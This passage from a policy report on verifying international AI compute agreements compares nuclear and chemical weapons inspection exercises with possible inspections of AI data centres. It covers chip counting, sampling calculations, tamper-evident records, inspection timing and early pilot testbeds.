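In the government exercises, inspectors gained confidence when they could keep the warhead isolated, understood how the building worked and had a host who volunteered help. They lost confidence when the host was vague or inconsistent. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that familiarity can be useful, because inspectors who know a site's routine can notice departures from it. But the two countries also warn that inspectors may mistake their trust in the host for confidence in the evidence.

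Most of these players came from friendly countries, and participants at the London workshop thought people from other backgrounds might have produced different results. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* describes a later exercise involving countries with and without nuclear weapons. Its participants concluded that inspectors from many states should be able to monitor dismantlement, although hard problems remained. The exercise adds views from a wider range of countries, but a walkthrough doesn't test a procedure against a host that is trying to cheat.

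### Was it ever a bomb?

Even a perfect chain of custody shows only that the object at the end came from the object at the start. If Torland had begun with a dummy, the inspectors would have followed it through the building. Britain and Norway called this the initialisation problem and did not solve it. The object in the 2009 exercise was actually a piece of cobalt in a mock casing, and the barrier correctly showed green.

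A host could cheat by removing some of the nuclear material from a real warhead beforehand, or by building an imitation that gives off similar radiation. A barrier that checks only for plutonium cannot detect either method if the box contains enough plutonium.

One remedy is to measure more properties. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a barrier that checked for plutonium, its isotopes and a minimum mass. An imitation would then have to contain a substantial amount of the right material, which would make cheating harder. But inspectors can check the mass only if the host declares a minimum, and a host may consider even that too revealing. The British and American teams found that no single technique could confirm every property a host might declare. The governments also expected that measurements could only ever show that an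 object was consistent with a nuclear weapon.

Documents help a little. Torland provided a partly blacked-out history of its Odin bomb, with serial numbers, dates and signatures, and let a few inspectors see the outer casing. The serial numbers matched, but a host able to build a convincing dummy could also forge the documents.

Cliff and colleagues thought the chain of custody had started too late. They suggested that inspectors take charge of a warhead at the military base, ideally as crews remove it from its missile, and seal it in a container there. A government that relies on a missile has good reason to keep a real warhead on it, so an object taken from a missile is more likely to be genuine than one the host brings out of storage. The host could still fit a dummy if it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. Starting earlier would also mean admitting foreign inspectors to an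 operational nuclear base, which none of the three UK–Norway exercises attempted.

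## Which lessons about access carry over to an AI data centre?

The access techniques from the earlier rehearsals suit checks on an AI data centre's hardware much better than checks on how that hardware is used. The inspectors in the UK–Norway exercises had to judge an object they were not allowed to see, whereas inspectors in a data centre would not know what the chips were computing even if the host opened every rack.

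### Four things to establish

Under a cap on training compute, inspectors would have to find out how many AI chips a site holds, how they are connected, whether they are doing the declared work, and whether the host has more chips at an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in a similar way and points out that a host planning to cheat will try to evade whichever check is least likely to catch it. Even a perfect chip count at one site is therefore of little use if nobody is looking for undeclared sites.

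Governments could soon start inspecting AI data centres in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection as usable now, though labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously.

Researchers differ on how much access inspectors would need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) often uses inspectors where technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, rely more on monitoring devices and information from staff. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by an Oxford-led group (Harack, Trager and colleagues), concentrates on checks that reveal no secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains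 a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that some freely downloadable models of 2025 had already passed.

| Proposal | Physical access | How inspectors would check what the chips compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors count chips, compare a random sample with a register and install cameras | Limits on the links between chips, or access to the host's code |
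| Baker and colleagues | Technicians fit sensors, and escorted inspectors check some of them for tampering | Sensor readings, repeated samples of the work, interviews and whistleblowers |
| Harack and colleagues | Both sides inspect all the hardware, then monitor it continuously | Confidential tests in a neutral data centre |
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors must be on site to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP | Review of training code and data, backed by cameras and sensors |

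All four proposals need people inside the building at some stage. Aaron Scher is an author of three of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate authors.

The draft treaty also requires less access where access would be hardest to get. Data centres important to national security could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. A challenge inspection would need consensus on an Executive Council. The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

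### What inspectors can see

| Inspectors look at | What they can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and serial numbers | How many chips of each type are there | What the chips are computing |
| Cables and network switches | Which chips can exchange data quickly | What data they exchange |
| Power and cooling | Roughly how much equipment is running | Whether it is training a model or answering requests |
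| Building plans and rooms | Whether the site has unexplained space | Whether the host has another site |

Counting chips is useful because it lets inspectors estimate the most training compute a site could supply in a given time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors who find only 16 H100s have little reason to ask what the chips are used for, unless the host can link them to chips elsewhere.

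Inspectors can use a site's power and cooling capacity to help check the declared number of chips. If a host declares 10,000 chips but has installed enough power for 30,000, inspectors know to ask about the difference, though the host may simply be planning to expand. They could also compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

### Why a rack does not reveal its use

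Training a model and running one look the same to an inspector walking through a data centre, because in both cases the chips multiply large tables of numbers, draw a lot of power and give off heat. Similarly, Harack and colleagues point out that satellite images and other outside information may reveal a data centre's size and roughly what hardware it holds, but not which of many possible jobs, lawful or not, the hardware is doing.

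Changes in power use over time may help an inspector tell whether a host is training a model. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a host could disguise training by running it, say, 20 per cent slower, a delay that a determined government could easily accept. They suggest that an inspector could read the code once while sensors record the power pattern of the approved work. After that, the inspector would need only the sensors. Many hosts would object to showing their code even once.

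It may be easier to write the rule so that a breach is visible. When many chips train a model together, groups of them work on different data and exchange corrections to the weights. This takes much faster links than sending text to users. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a hall into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

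Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes. One full exchange is then 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a link that carries one gigabit per second. In a training run with 100,000 exchanges, the data transfer alone would take five years. The same link could easily carry the text that a pod sends to its users.

The limit has weaknesses. If the host found a way to exchange corrections only once every 100 steps, the wait would fall from five years to less than three weeks. A pod could also train a model by itself. At the chip speed used in this report's earlier examples, 128 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days, though they would need about 60 years to reach 10^26. Slow links would also hinder some permitted work, such as generating video.

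### Opening 100 racks out of 2,000

Random selection should work at least as well on racks as it did on the RAF's bunkers, because racks in the same hall are often nearly identical. In a hall with 2,000 racks of 64 chips each, for example, the host might declare that every rack has only slow links to the others but secretly connect some with fast cables. Inspectors could then open 100 racks chosen at random.

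The sampling formula from the British trials gives the chance that inspectors open at least one of the illegal racks. The table also shows how long those racks would take to reach two possible caps, if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Illegal racks (of 2,000) | Chance of opening at least one | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 45 days | 12 years |
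| 50 | 93% | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| 200 | More than 99.9% | 2 days | 7 months |

Whether opening 100 racks is enough depends on the cap. To break a cap of 10^26 in a reasonable time, a host would need far more than ten racks, and inspectors would very probably find one of them. Ten racks could break the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 in about six weeks, and inspectors who opened 100 racks would miss all ten 60 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would have to open just over 500 racks, which would take one pair of inspectors about 170 hours at 20 minutes a rack.

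These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an illegal connection. If they recognise only half of the ones they see, their chance of finding at least one of 50 illegal racks falls from 93 to about 72 per cent. However, inspectors who find a fast cable can follow it to the other racks, and they can start at the network switches instead of choosing racks at random. It would make sense to trace the cables first and then check randomly selected racks to catch what the tracing missed.

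Checking the hardware cannot detect a violation that is only in the software, even if inspectors open all 2,000 racks, because a rack with the right chips and cables passes the check whatever it is computing.

### What the host has to protect

A host's most valuable secret is probably its model weights. Its training code and algorithms could help a competitor build a similar model for less, and they are small enough to copy quickly. The data centre may also hold customers' medical or bank records, and an army or intelligence agency may be using some of the chips.

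Even the location of a military host's chips may be secret, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues suggest studying whether inspectors could check a data centre built into containers before the host moves it to an undisclosed place under continuous monitoring. They also advise governments not to put AI chips next to other secret equipment, because doing so would make every later inspection harder.

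An escorted tour of a data centre puts secrets at less risk than a tour of a warhead plant would, because nobody can read a model's weights by looking at a server. The host could turn off screens and cover customers' names and unrelated machines, while leaving serial numbers, sockets and cables in view. If the host insisted on covering a whole rack, inspectors could measure the power going into it. A rack that draws almost no power is not running 64 AI chips at that moment, although it may have been running them the day before.

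The greater danger is that inspectors could copy data onto a small storage device or leave a transmitter behind. Inspectors entered the RAF bunkers without portable instruments, and the draft treaty similarly forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training site. They would still need a way to record thousands of serial numbers. The host could supply a scanner, but the inspectors would then have to check that its readings were genuine, the same problem Britain and Norway had with their information barrier.

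### A computer that answers yes or no

Several AI proposals would check a computing job much as the UK–Norway information barrier checked a warhead, by releasing only a simple result. In the version that Harack and colleagues describe, the check has four steps:

1. While the host's chips work, a security feature in the chips or a device on the network produces a short code from the data and programs they use. The code reveals nothing about them, but it would no longer match if the host changed anything later.
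2. The host sends the real data and programs, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the code.
4. They test whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspecting side supplies and operates computers, while the host controls the space around them and checks everything that leaves. The computers could repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run and compare the results to confirm that the run happened.

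As with the barrier, both sides have to trust the machine. Britain and Norway could keep their device simple, but a modern AI chip is extremely complicated. Harack and colleagues think that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip, and that methods which come close would destroy it. Separate monitoring devices could use older, simpler chips, which might be made jointly. The two sides could also make spare devices and take apart a random selection, as the UK–Norway project planned to do.

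Security features in existing chips have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used these kinds of features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. This was a useful start, but Anthropic was a willing partner, so the pilot could not test how well the features would withstand a government trying to defeat them.

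A yes also covers only the work that the host declared. The UK–Norway barrier could not show that the object in the box was a bomb, and a confidential test cannot show that the declared job was the only one. Inspectors would have to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of confirmed work

A hall with 10,000 chips provides 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of them, the other 1.2 million are enough for about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That would exceed the draft treaty's cap but be less than 2 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP cap. Power sensors could reduce the unconfirmed share, but they are not precise enough to eliminate it.

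Harack and colleagues think governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but stress that developers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the necessary devices. An inspection now would therefore have to rely on counting chips, tracing cables, reading records and asking questions, unless the host was willing to show its code.

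### Sites nobody has declared

Inspectors can check a suspected site, but they need someone else to find it. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Baker and colleagues treat inspections as only a supplement for finding hidden sites, since a host could put chips underground or spread them over many small sites.

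Most of the proposals therefore include tracking chips from the few factories that make them. This limits how many chips could be missing, but the tracking has to be very thorough. If factories had made a million chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent, the other 10,000 could complete a training run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

Inspectors have an easier job at an undeclared site, once they reach it, than at a declared one. The draft treaty requires governments to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. If inspectors find 5,000 chips in a building that is supposed to be a warehouse, the host has broken the treaty, and nobody has to work out what the chips were computing. The practice chemical weapons inspections are most useful in this case, because the inspectors are looking for objects that should not be there.

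### Does the comparison with chemical weapons hold?

One objection to applying these lessons to AI is that AI chips are general-purpose and nerve agents are not. A nerve agent has almost no lawful use beyond small quantities for research or protection, so finding a full tank of it is nearly conclusive evidence of a violation. Finding AI chips is much weaker evidence, because the same chip can be used to design a drug or train a banned model.

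This is a good reason not to expect an AI inspection to produce anything like a positive laboratory test. But chemical inspectors have the same difficulty with toxic chemicals that factories use every day, and they handle it by comparing what came in with what went out. Counting chip-hours is the same kind of check, although a record of computing is easier to invent than a tonne of product. Governments can also reduce the problem by requiring things inspectors can see, such as registered chips and slow links.

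A further difficulty is that a host can change what its chips are doing in minutes, whereas a stockpile of shells will usually still be there the next day. A short inspection may therefore find only permitted work. To address this, the draft treaty provides for continuous monitoring of declared sites with cameras, sensors and inspectors. Visiting inspectors would then mainly check that the equipment still worked and that nobody had tampered with it, which they can do in a few days.

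Chemical inspectors also have a fairly stable target, because the lethal dose of a nerve agent does not change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, a model that takes 200 racks to train today would take about seven in three years. Inspectors opening 100 of the 2,000 racks would then have a 30 per cent chance of finding at least one of the seven, compared with near certainty today. Governments could lower the cap as methods improved, but inspectors would have to open more racks each time. The draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would be much harder to police than a hall full of chips.

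A cap on training may not cover everything that matters. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. But AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so governments might also want to restrict some uses of finished models. Slow links would not help restrict those uses, because they are designed to let models run.

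Finally, governments may care more about AI than they did about chemical weapons. Harack and colleagues note that states agreed to give up chemical weapons when the leading powers already had nuclear ones. They write that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never accepted significant limits on an important military technology that had no substitute. The British trials partly address this concern because they showed that a government could let inspectors into a nuclear weapons store and still keep its secrets. But Britain was inspecting itself and was not being asked to give up the weapons in the bunkers.

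## Do the lessons on timing and obstruction hold for AI computing?

A host can erase computer files in minutes but needs days to remove the chips from a large hall. The waiting times in the chemical weapons treaty would therefore ruin a search for digital evidence but do much less harm to a count of hardware.

### How long evidence lasts

Chemical weapons can leave traces for years, though the traces don't always survive. In June 1992 a forensic team took soil from bomb craters near a Kurdish village in northern Iraq. Human Rights Watch (1993) reported that a British defence laboratory found traces of sarin and mustard gas in it, years after the attack. *Nature breaks up Iraqi toxic trail* reported that the same laboratory found none of the agents it was looking for in soil from Halabja, where an Iraqi attack killed an estimated 5,000 people in 1988, or from two other attack sites. All these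 samples came from open ground, so they are weak evidence of how often inspectors would find residues in a factory vessel that workers had scrubbed.

A host that wants to hide a banned training run can delete the weights, code and logs, and the chips will look the same as before. It can also send the weights elsewhere first and keep the model. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second:

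transfer time = 2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 160 seconds

A link a hundred times slower would still finish the transfer in four and a half hours. For the transfer to take 108 hours, the link would have to be limited to about 41 megabits per second, slower than many home connections.

Evidence can also disappear when no one is trying to hide it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a company may update or retire a model between an incident and the investigation. Investigators who depend on the company's running model then can't examine the version involved in the incident.

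On the other hand, people often forget where they have left copies. In a copyright lawsuit, a Meta representative testified that the company had found no evidence of what it had downloaded from LibGen, a pirate library. Meta produced a former employee's logs of the 2022 downloads only in April 2025, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). Inspectors might also find forgotten copies, but a chemical weapons inspection lasts 84 hours, while a lawsuit can go on for years.

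### What a host could do in 108 hours

The chemical treaty's 108-hour wait, which is meant to give a host time to protect unrelated secrets, would also give it time to go on computing. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

operations in 108 hours = 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 388,800 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^25

| Wait | Operations at this site | Compared with a 10^24 cap | Compared with a 10^26 cap |
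|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (draft AI treaty) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 times the cap | 3% |
| 108 hours (chemical treaty, after landing) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16 times | 16% |
| 9 days (roughly the longest test-ban warning) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 31 times | 31% |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for free download the same year. The site could train either model three times over in the 108 hours. The biggest runs need far more. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of chips working for several months, and 100,000 chips working for 90 days would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. The 108 hours are 5 per cent of that time, so the delay would let a host finish a run of that size that was nearly done but not carry out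 a whole one.

The same site would exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 in less than seven hours, so even the draft's 24-hour wait is too long to prevent a violation. The 24 hours begin only when the Executive Council calls for the inspection, and the draft's inspection article sets no deadline for the Council's decision. The United States and China sit on the Council, so either would know about a request to inspect it throughout the debate. In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Mark Daley, a Canadian professor and AI official, writes that a system which detects a banned run only after the host has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning."

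Moving the chips themselves is much slower. At 64 chips to a rack, the site has about 1,560 racks. If ten crews work around the clock and each needs three hours to disconnect and load a rack, clearing the site takes almost 20 days. In 108 hours they could remove 360 racks, or 23 per cent of the chips. Inspectors would still find the rest, and 360 empty spaces that had power and cooling.

This protection depends on the size of the site. The same crews could load ten racks in three hours, probably onto one lorry, and ten racks could perform 10^24 operations in about six weeks. Under the chemical treaty, a full day can pass before anyone has to record departures, which would be long enough to empty a small hidden site.

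Remote inspections could close part of that gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs, in which a remote auditor directs someone carrying a camera through the building. A walkthrough could begin within hours of a request and record the racks before anyone had time to move many of them. But the host would be holding the camera, so inspectors would have to confirm that the video showed the right building.

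### Records made before anyone asks

Inspectors could tolerate a long wait if the host had already committed itself to a record of what its chips had done. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this might work:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the data that enter and leave groups of servers.
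2. Each device turns the data into hashes, short codes like the ones Harack and colleagues would use to expose later changes.
3. The host and the inspecting side both keep the hashes. Only the host keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random. The host has to put the matching data into a secure system inside its own building, which checks them and releases only a short result.

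If the data are missing or do not match, the host fails the check. Deleting a file would then create evidence of a violation instead of destroying it. The chance of noticing depends on how much is missing:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share of records missing)^(number of random checks)

If a host has deleted 1 per cent of its records, 300 checks will find a gap about 95 per cent of the time. A short violation is harder to catch. The 100,000 chips take about seven hours to reach 10^24 operations, and those hours make up 0.3 per cent of a 100-day record. If the host deletes only those hours, 300 checks will find the gap 58 per cent of the time and 1,000 checks about 94 per cent.

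Inspectors need more than one kind of record, and the two sides could divide them up as follows.

| Record | What it would show | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of network traffic | Whether the host later produces the original data | Both sides |
| The traffic itself | What the chips were working on | Host only |
| Logs of computing jobs | Which chips the host says it used, when and for what | Host, with hashes kept outside |
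| Power readings | Roughly how hard the chips worked, and when | Both sides |
| Chip register and gate video | Which chips arrived or left | International inspectors |

Programmers can link the entries in a log so that nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the links after it. But a host can still delete the most recent entries, and the rest of the log will look intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a log for AI agents, acknowledges that investigators need copies stored on another machine to detect the deletion.

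*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the uplink, the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would leave fewer devices to guard than recording at each group of servers, and a 2-terabyte transfer would have to pass through the uplink. But inspectors would not see the exchanges between servers inside the building.

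Daley warns that even summary reports on chip use, taken as a series, might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A rival that combined the reports with satellite images and data on power use and hiring could learn about the laboratory's schedule for developing models. Daley wants experts to test how much such reports reveal when inspectors ask for them repeatedly, and wants limits on how long anyone may keep them.

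These systems are not ready for use between rival governments. Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks experts to find its faults. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice inspections with continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's developers say this level is not yet feasible. No such record would exist at an undeclared site, so inspectors there would have to rely on finding the chips.

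### Obstruction in a data centre

**Customer confidentiality.** A host could keep inspectors away from a machine because it holds customers' data. The chemical treaty's main remedy is to make the host offer some other proof, which would work if the host could run Cankaya's kind of check. The treaty's list of protective measures is a worse model because it allows a host to log off its computers, according to the text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. At a chemical plant inspectors can still look at the tanks, but in a data centre the computers hold most of the evidence. An AI agreement would have to limit the right to log off, and operators could state in their contracts that inspectors may check how customers use the chips.

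One company may own a data centre's building, another may own the chips, and several more may rent the chips. In the United States, each owner who refused an inspection could force officials to get another warrant. Britain avoids this problem with a single authorisation that no court can delay. The same approach would work just as well for data centres if governments passed such laws beforehand.

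An on-site inspection would not reach records in another country. In April 2024 European Commission inspectors visited the Polish and Dutch premises of Nuctech, a Chinese security-equipment group, and asked for work e-mails stored on servers in China. Nuctech challenged the inspection decision, according to *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. An AI agreement could avoid this kind of dispute by requiring operators to keep their records in the same country as the chips.

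Data centres contain high-voltage equipment, so some safety restrictions on visitors would be genuine. At the British warhead site, the host used safety rules to limit visits to 75 minutes. The remedy from that exercise was to agree on definitions and visiting times in advance. This should work better in a data centre because a server hall contains no explosives. If the operator's technicians work there for whole shifts, the host would find it hard to explain why trained inspectors could not.

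**Staff sent home.** Inspectors could again ask for an organisation chart at the airport and name the people they want to interview. But the engineers who run the training jobs may work in another city and never enter the building, so inspectors would have to name them too. The missing key might be a password. In the fictional chemical weapons case, inspectors could have posted someone at a locked door until the key was found, but someone standing next to a locked server cannot stop an engineer elsewhere from erasing it.

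Exit monitoring fails when a host moves workloads to another site. The chemical treaty's exit rules cover vehicles travelling by land, air and water, and the draft AI treaty adds people, but neither mentions data cables. Inspectors could ask the host to disconnect the site, but that would cut off innocent customers, and the chemical treaty forbids exit checks that unreasonably hamper normal work. Recording traffic at the uplink is less disruptive. It could show that a large amount of data had left, but not what the receiving site did with it. To find that out, inspectors would have to visit the receiving site too, and it might be in a country outside the agreement.

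Scher and Thiergart expect advances in training methods to let many data centres act as one. A host could then admit inspectors to one campus and say that the suspicious work had happened on another. The chemical treaty's rules do not suit this case. According to Tucker, the state requesting an inspection must draw the perimeter as one continuous line, even if the site is made up of separate areas. A line around five distant campuses could enclose whole cities.

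The earlier advice to accept a tolerable perimeter quickly would also fail, since inspectors would be settling for one campus while the others kept running. Defining the site by its network would be better, because a request would then cover every building whose chips worked on the same job. But a team of 30 could then do no more than guard one gate at each of five campuses (5 gates × 2 people × 3 shifts). The draft treaty also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each campus counted separately, one request covering five campuses would use a quarter of them.

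Any of these disputes can end in a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a host's refusal to cooperate as presumed evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This would make refusal less attractive to a violator, but it would also punish an honest host that refuses in order to protect other secrets. They also mention a narrower option, which is to treat refusal as a procedural violation. That seems fairer if it applies only when the host has rejected every agreed alternative.

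### Who would dare to ask?

No government has ever requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection, and accusing the United States or China over AI would take at least as much courage. Participants at Tucker's 2002 workshop thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the chemical treaty, partly because each request would seem less exceptional. They also warned that an unfounded request could do as much damage as never requesting an inspection at all.

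The draft AI treaty's consensus rule seems to give states even less reason to request an inspection, since a Council member could veto an inspection of its own sites. A version published as *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority. On a larger council, this would stop one state from blocking an inspection alone, but on a council of two, a majority still requires both members.

Giving inspections to an international body does not remove the need for an accuser. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that such bodies carry out nine of the 13 challenge procedures in a dataset of arms control agreements, but only 21 per cent of all the inspection and monitoring procedures. But the OPCW, which is one of these bodies, cannot start a challenge inspection until a state asks for one.

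In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a global network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, plus readings that operators volunteer. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to request one. They argue that verification should not depend on an accusation because states tend not to accuse a violator backed by a great power. An automatic trigger would also help a government that feared retaliation or did not want to expose its spies.

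False alarms are the most obvious difficulty. Suppose the network checks 500 data centres every day and raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks. That makes about 183 false alarms a year. If there is one real violation a year and the network has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, only about one alarm in 200 will be genuine, and governments would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The network could add steps between the alarm and the inspection, such as asking the host for an explanation and then checking a random sample of its records. If each step dismissed 90 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real ones, about two false alarms a year would lead to an inspection, and roughly one inspection in four would concern a real violation. The extra steps take time, but the delay matters less if the host has already committed to its records.

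Even then, someone has to decide what an anomaly means. Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. If inspectors treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if they accept every excuse, a violator can blame the equipment. Cankaya suggests testing the system to learn which faults are normal, then agreeing on a limit for those faults and on the stages of an investigation.

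A host could also manipulate the trigger. It might run its chips more slowly to stay below the alarm level, or stop volunteering readings. It could also set off alarms with harmless causes until inspectors grew tired of them. A rival that hacked the sensors could cause an inspection without accusing anyone. Requiring two independent signals, such as power use and network traffic, would make false triggers harder to arrange but real violations easier to miss.

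States would still have to consent to this when they joined, and the test-ban treaty suggests that many would not. It has a worldwide monitoring network, yet its negotiators still required a member to request an inspection and 30 members of the Council to vote for it. A more realistic version might borrow the chemical treaty's rule, so that an alarm leads to an inspection unless a large majority votes to stop it. No state would then have to accuse another, and governments would keep some control. The host could still refuse to let inspectors in. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the rules on triggers and access for later work.

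### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

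Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared the visits would allow, and that neither came from science.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random and always recognised a test. The offer of three inspections would have given them a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and the offer of seven a 55 per cent chance. The calculation does not show whether 28 per cent was enough to deter cheating or whether 55 per cent was worth the extra intrusion.

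Governments negotiating an AI agreement would face the same kind of choice, since they would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. The draft treaty's limit of 20 inspections a year is also a political choice. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Negotiators would then demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying and lead hosts to offer less.

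Daley accepts that technical facts still rule out some choices. If a site can break a cap in seven hours, inspectors who arrive the next day cannot prevent it, whatever compromise is reached on the number of inspections. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a fast challenge process. He also recommends that governments test the equipment together before their positions become fixed. Scientists from several countries spent two decades doing this for the test-ban treaty. That would be far too slow for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises.

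## How could a first practice inspection of an AI data centre be run?

As of the end of November 2026, no government, AI security institute, university or company appears to have published the results of a mock inspection of an AI data centre, though someone may have held one in private. The public work consists of hardware pilots, workshops and proposals.

### Pilots and workshops so far

The nearest thing to a practice inspection is a test site that the start-up Lucid Computing runs inside a government-funded research institute. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, running real workloads. Lucid is fitting them with devices to check where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute's specialists then try to defeat the devices, for example by faking power readings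 or sending data through hidden network channels.

Lucid does not see the attackers' plan in advance, and the rules for publishing results, including failures, must be settled before testing starts. Lucid has set itself pass marks, such as estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent. The project runs for 18 months and has no published results yet. Lucid acknowledges that nobody knows how to scale the design from two servers to 100,000 chips. The project tests instruments rather than an inspection, since it involves no accusation and no visiting team.

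Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a second pilot on a rack of H200 chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, devices on the network will copy traffic so that a separate system can repeat parts of the computing and compare the results. Lucid reports that Amodo, in a review of the whole field, rated physical security and audits as "not on track" and found that nobody had begun attacking the repeat-computing method.

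Two other groups have met to plan, but neither inspected a data centre. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, describes a two-day meeting in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed what to build first. In April 2026, about 60 people spent two days studying arms control data at the event that produced the proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

IFP, an American think tank, has proposed an exercise in which teams from national AI institutes or companies would each get a small cluster of chips and make mock agreements about how to use it. One suggested rule is that a cluster may run models but not train them. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

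Such a contest would have opponents who really want to win, which most government exercises have lacked. IFP accepts that these opponents would still be weaker than a major power's intelligence services. A contest would probably also miss some kinds of cheating, such as blackmailing an employee, so IFP wants experts to look for those on paper. One advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal test cluster for the contest might cost tens of millions.

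### Should trials come first or last?

Belfield's (2024) plan for an international AI agency, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts "trial data centre audits and inspections" in the last of five phases. Before that, governments would evaluate models, link their AI institutes, agree on standards and begin remote monitoring. Inspectors would then check randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features. Belfield calls this a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA took 13 years to agree on its model rules for inspections.

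That order makes sense for inspections with legal force, since inspectors need a standard to check against, but it makes less sense for rehearsals. Governments held their chemical weapons trials before they had a treaty, and Britain's trials helped to shape its text. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly recommends building an incomplete system early, so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Belfield also wants pilot projects to develop procedures that do not leak secrets, so the disagreement is mostly about timing.

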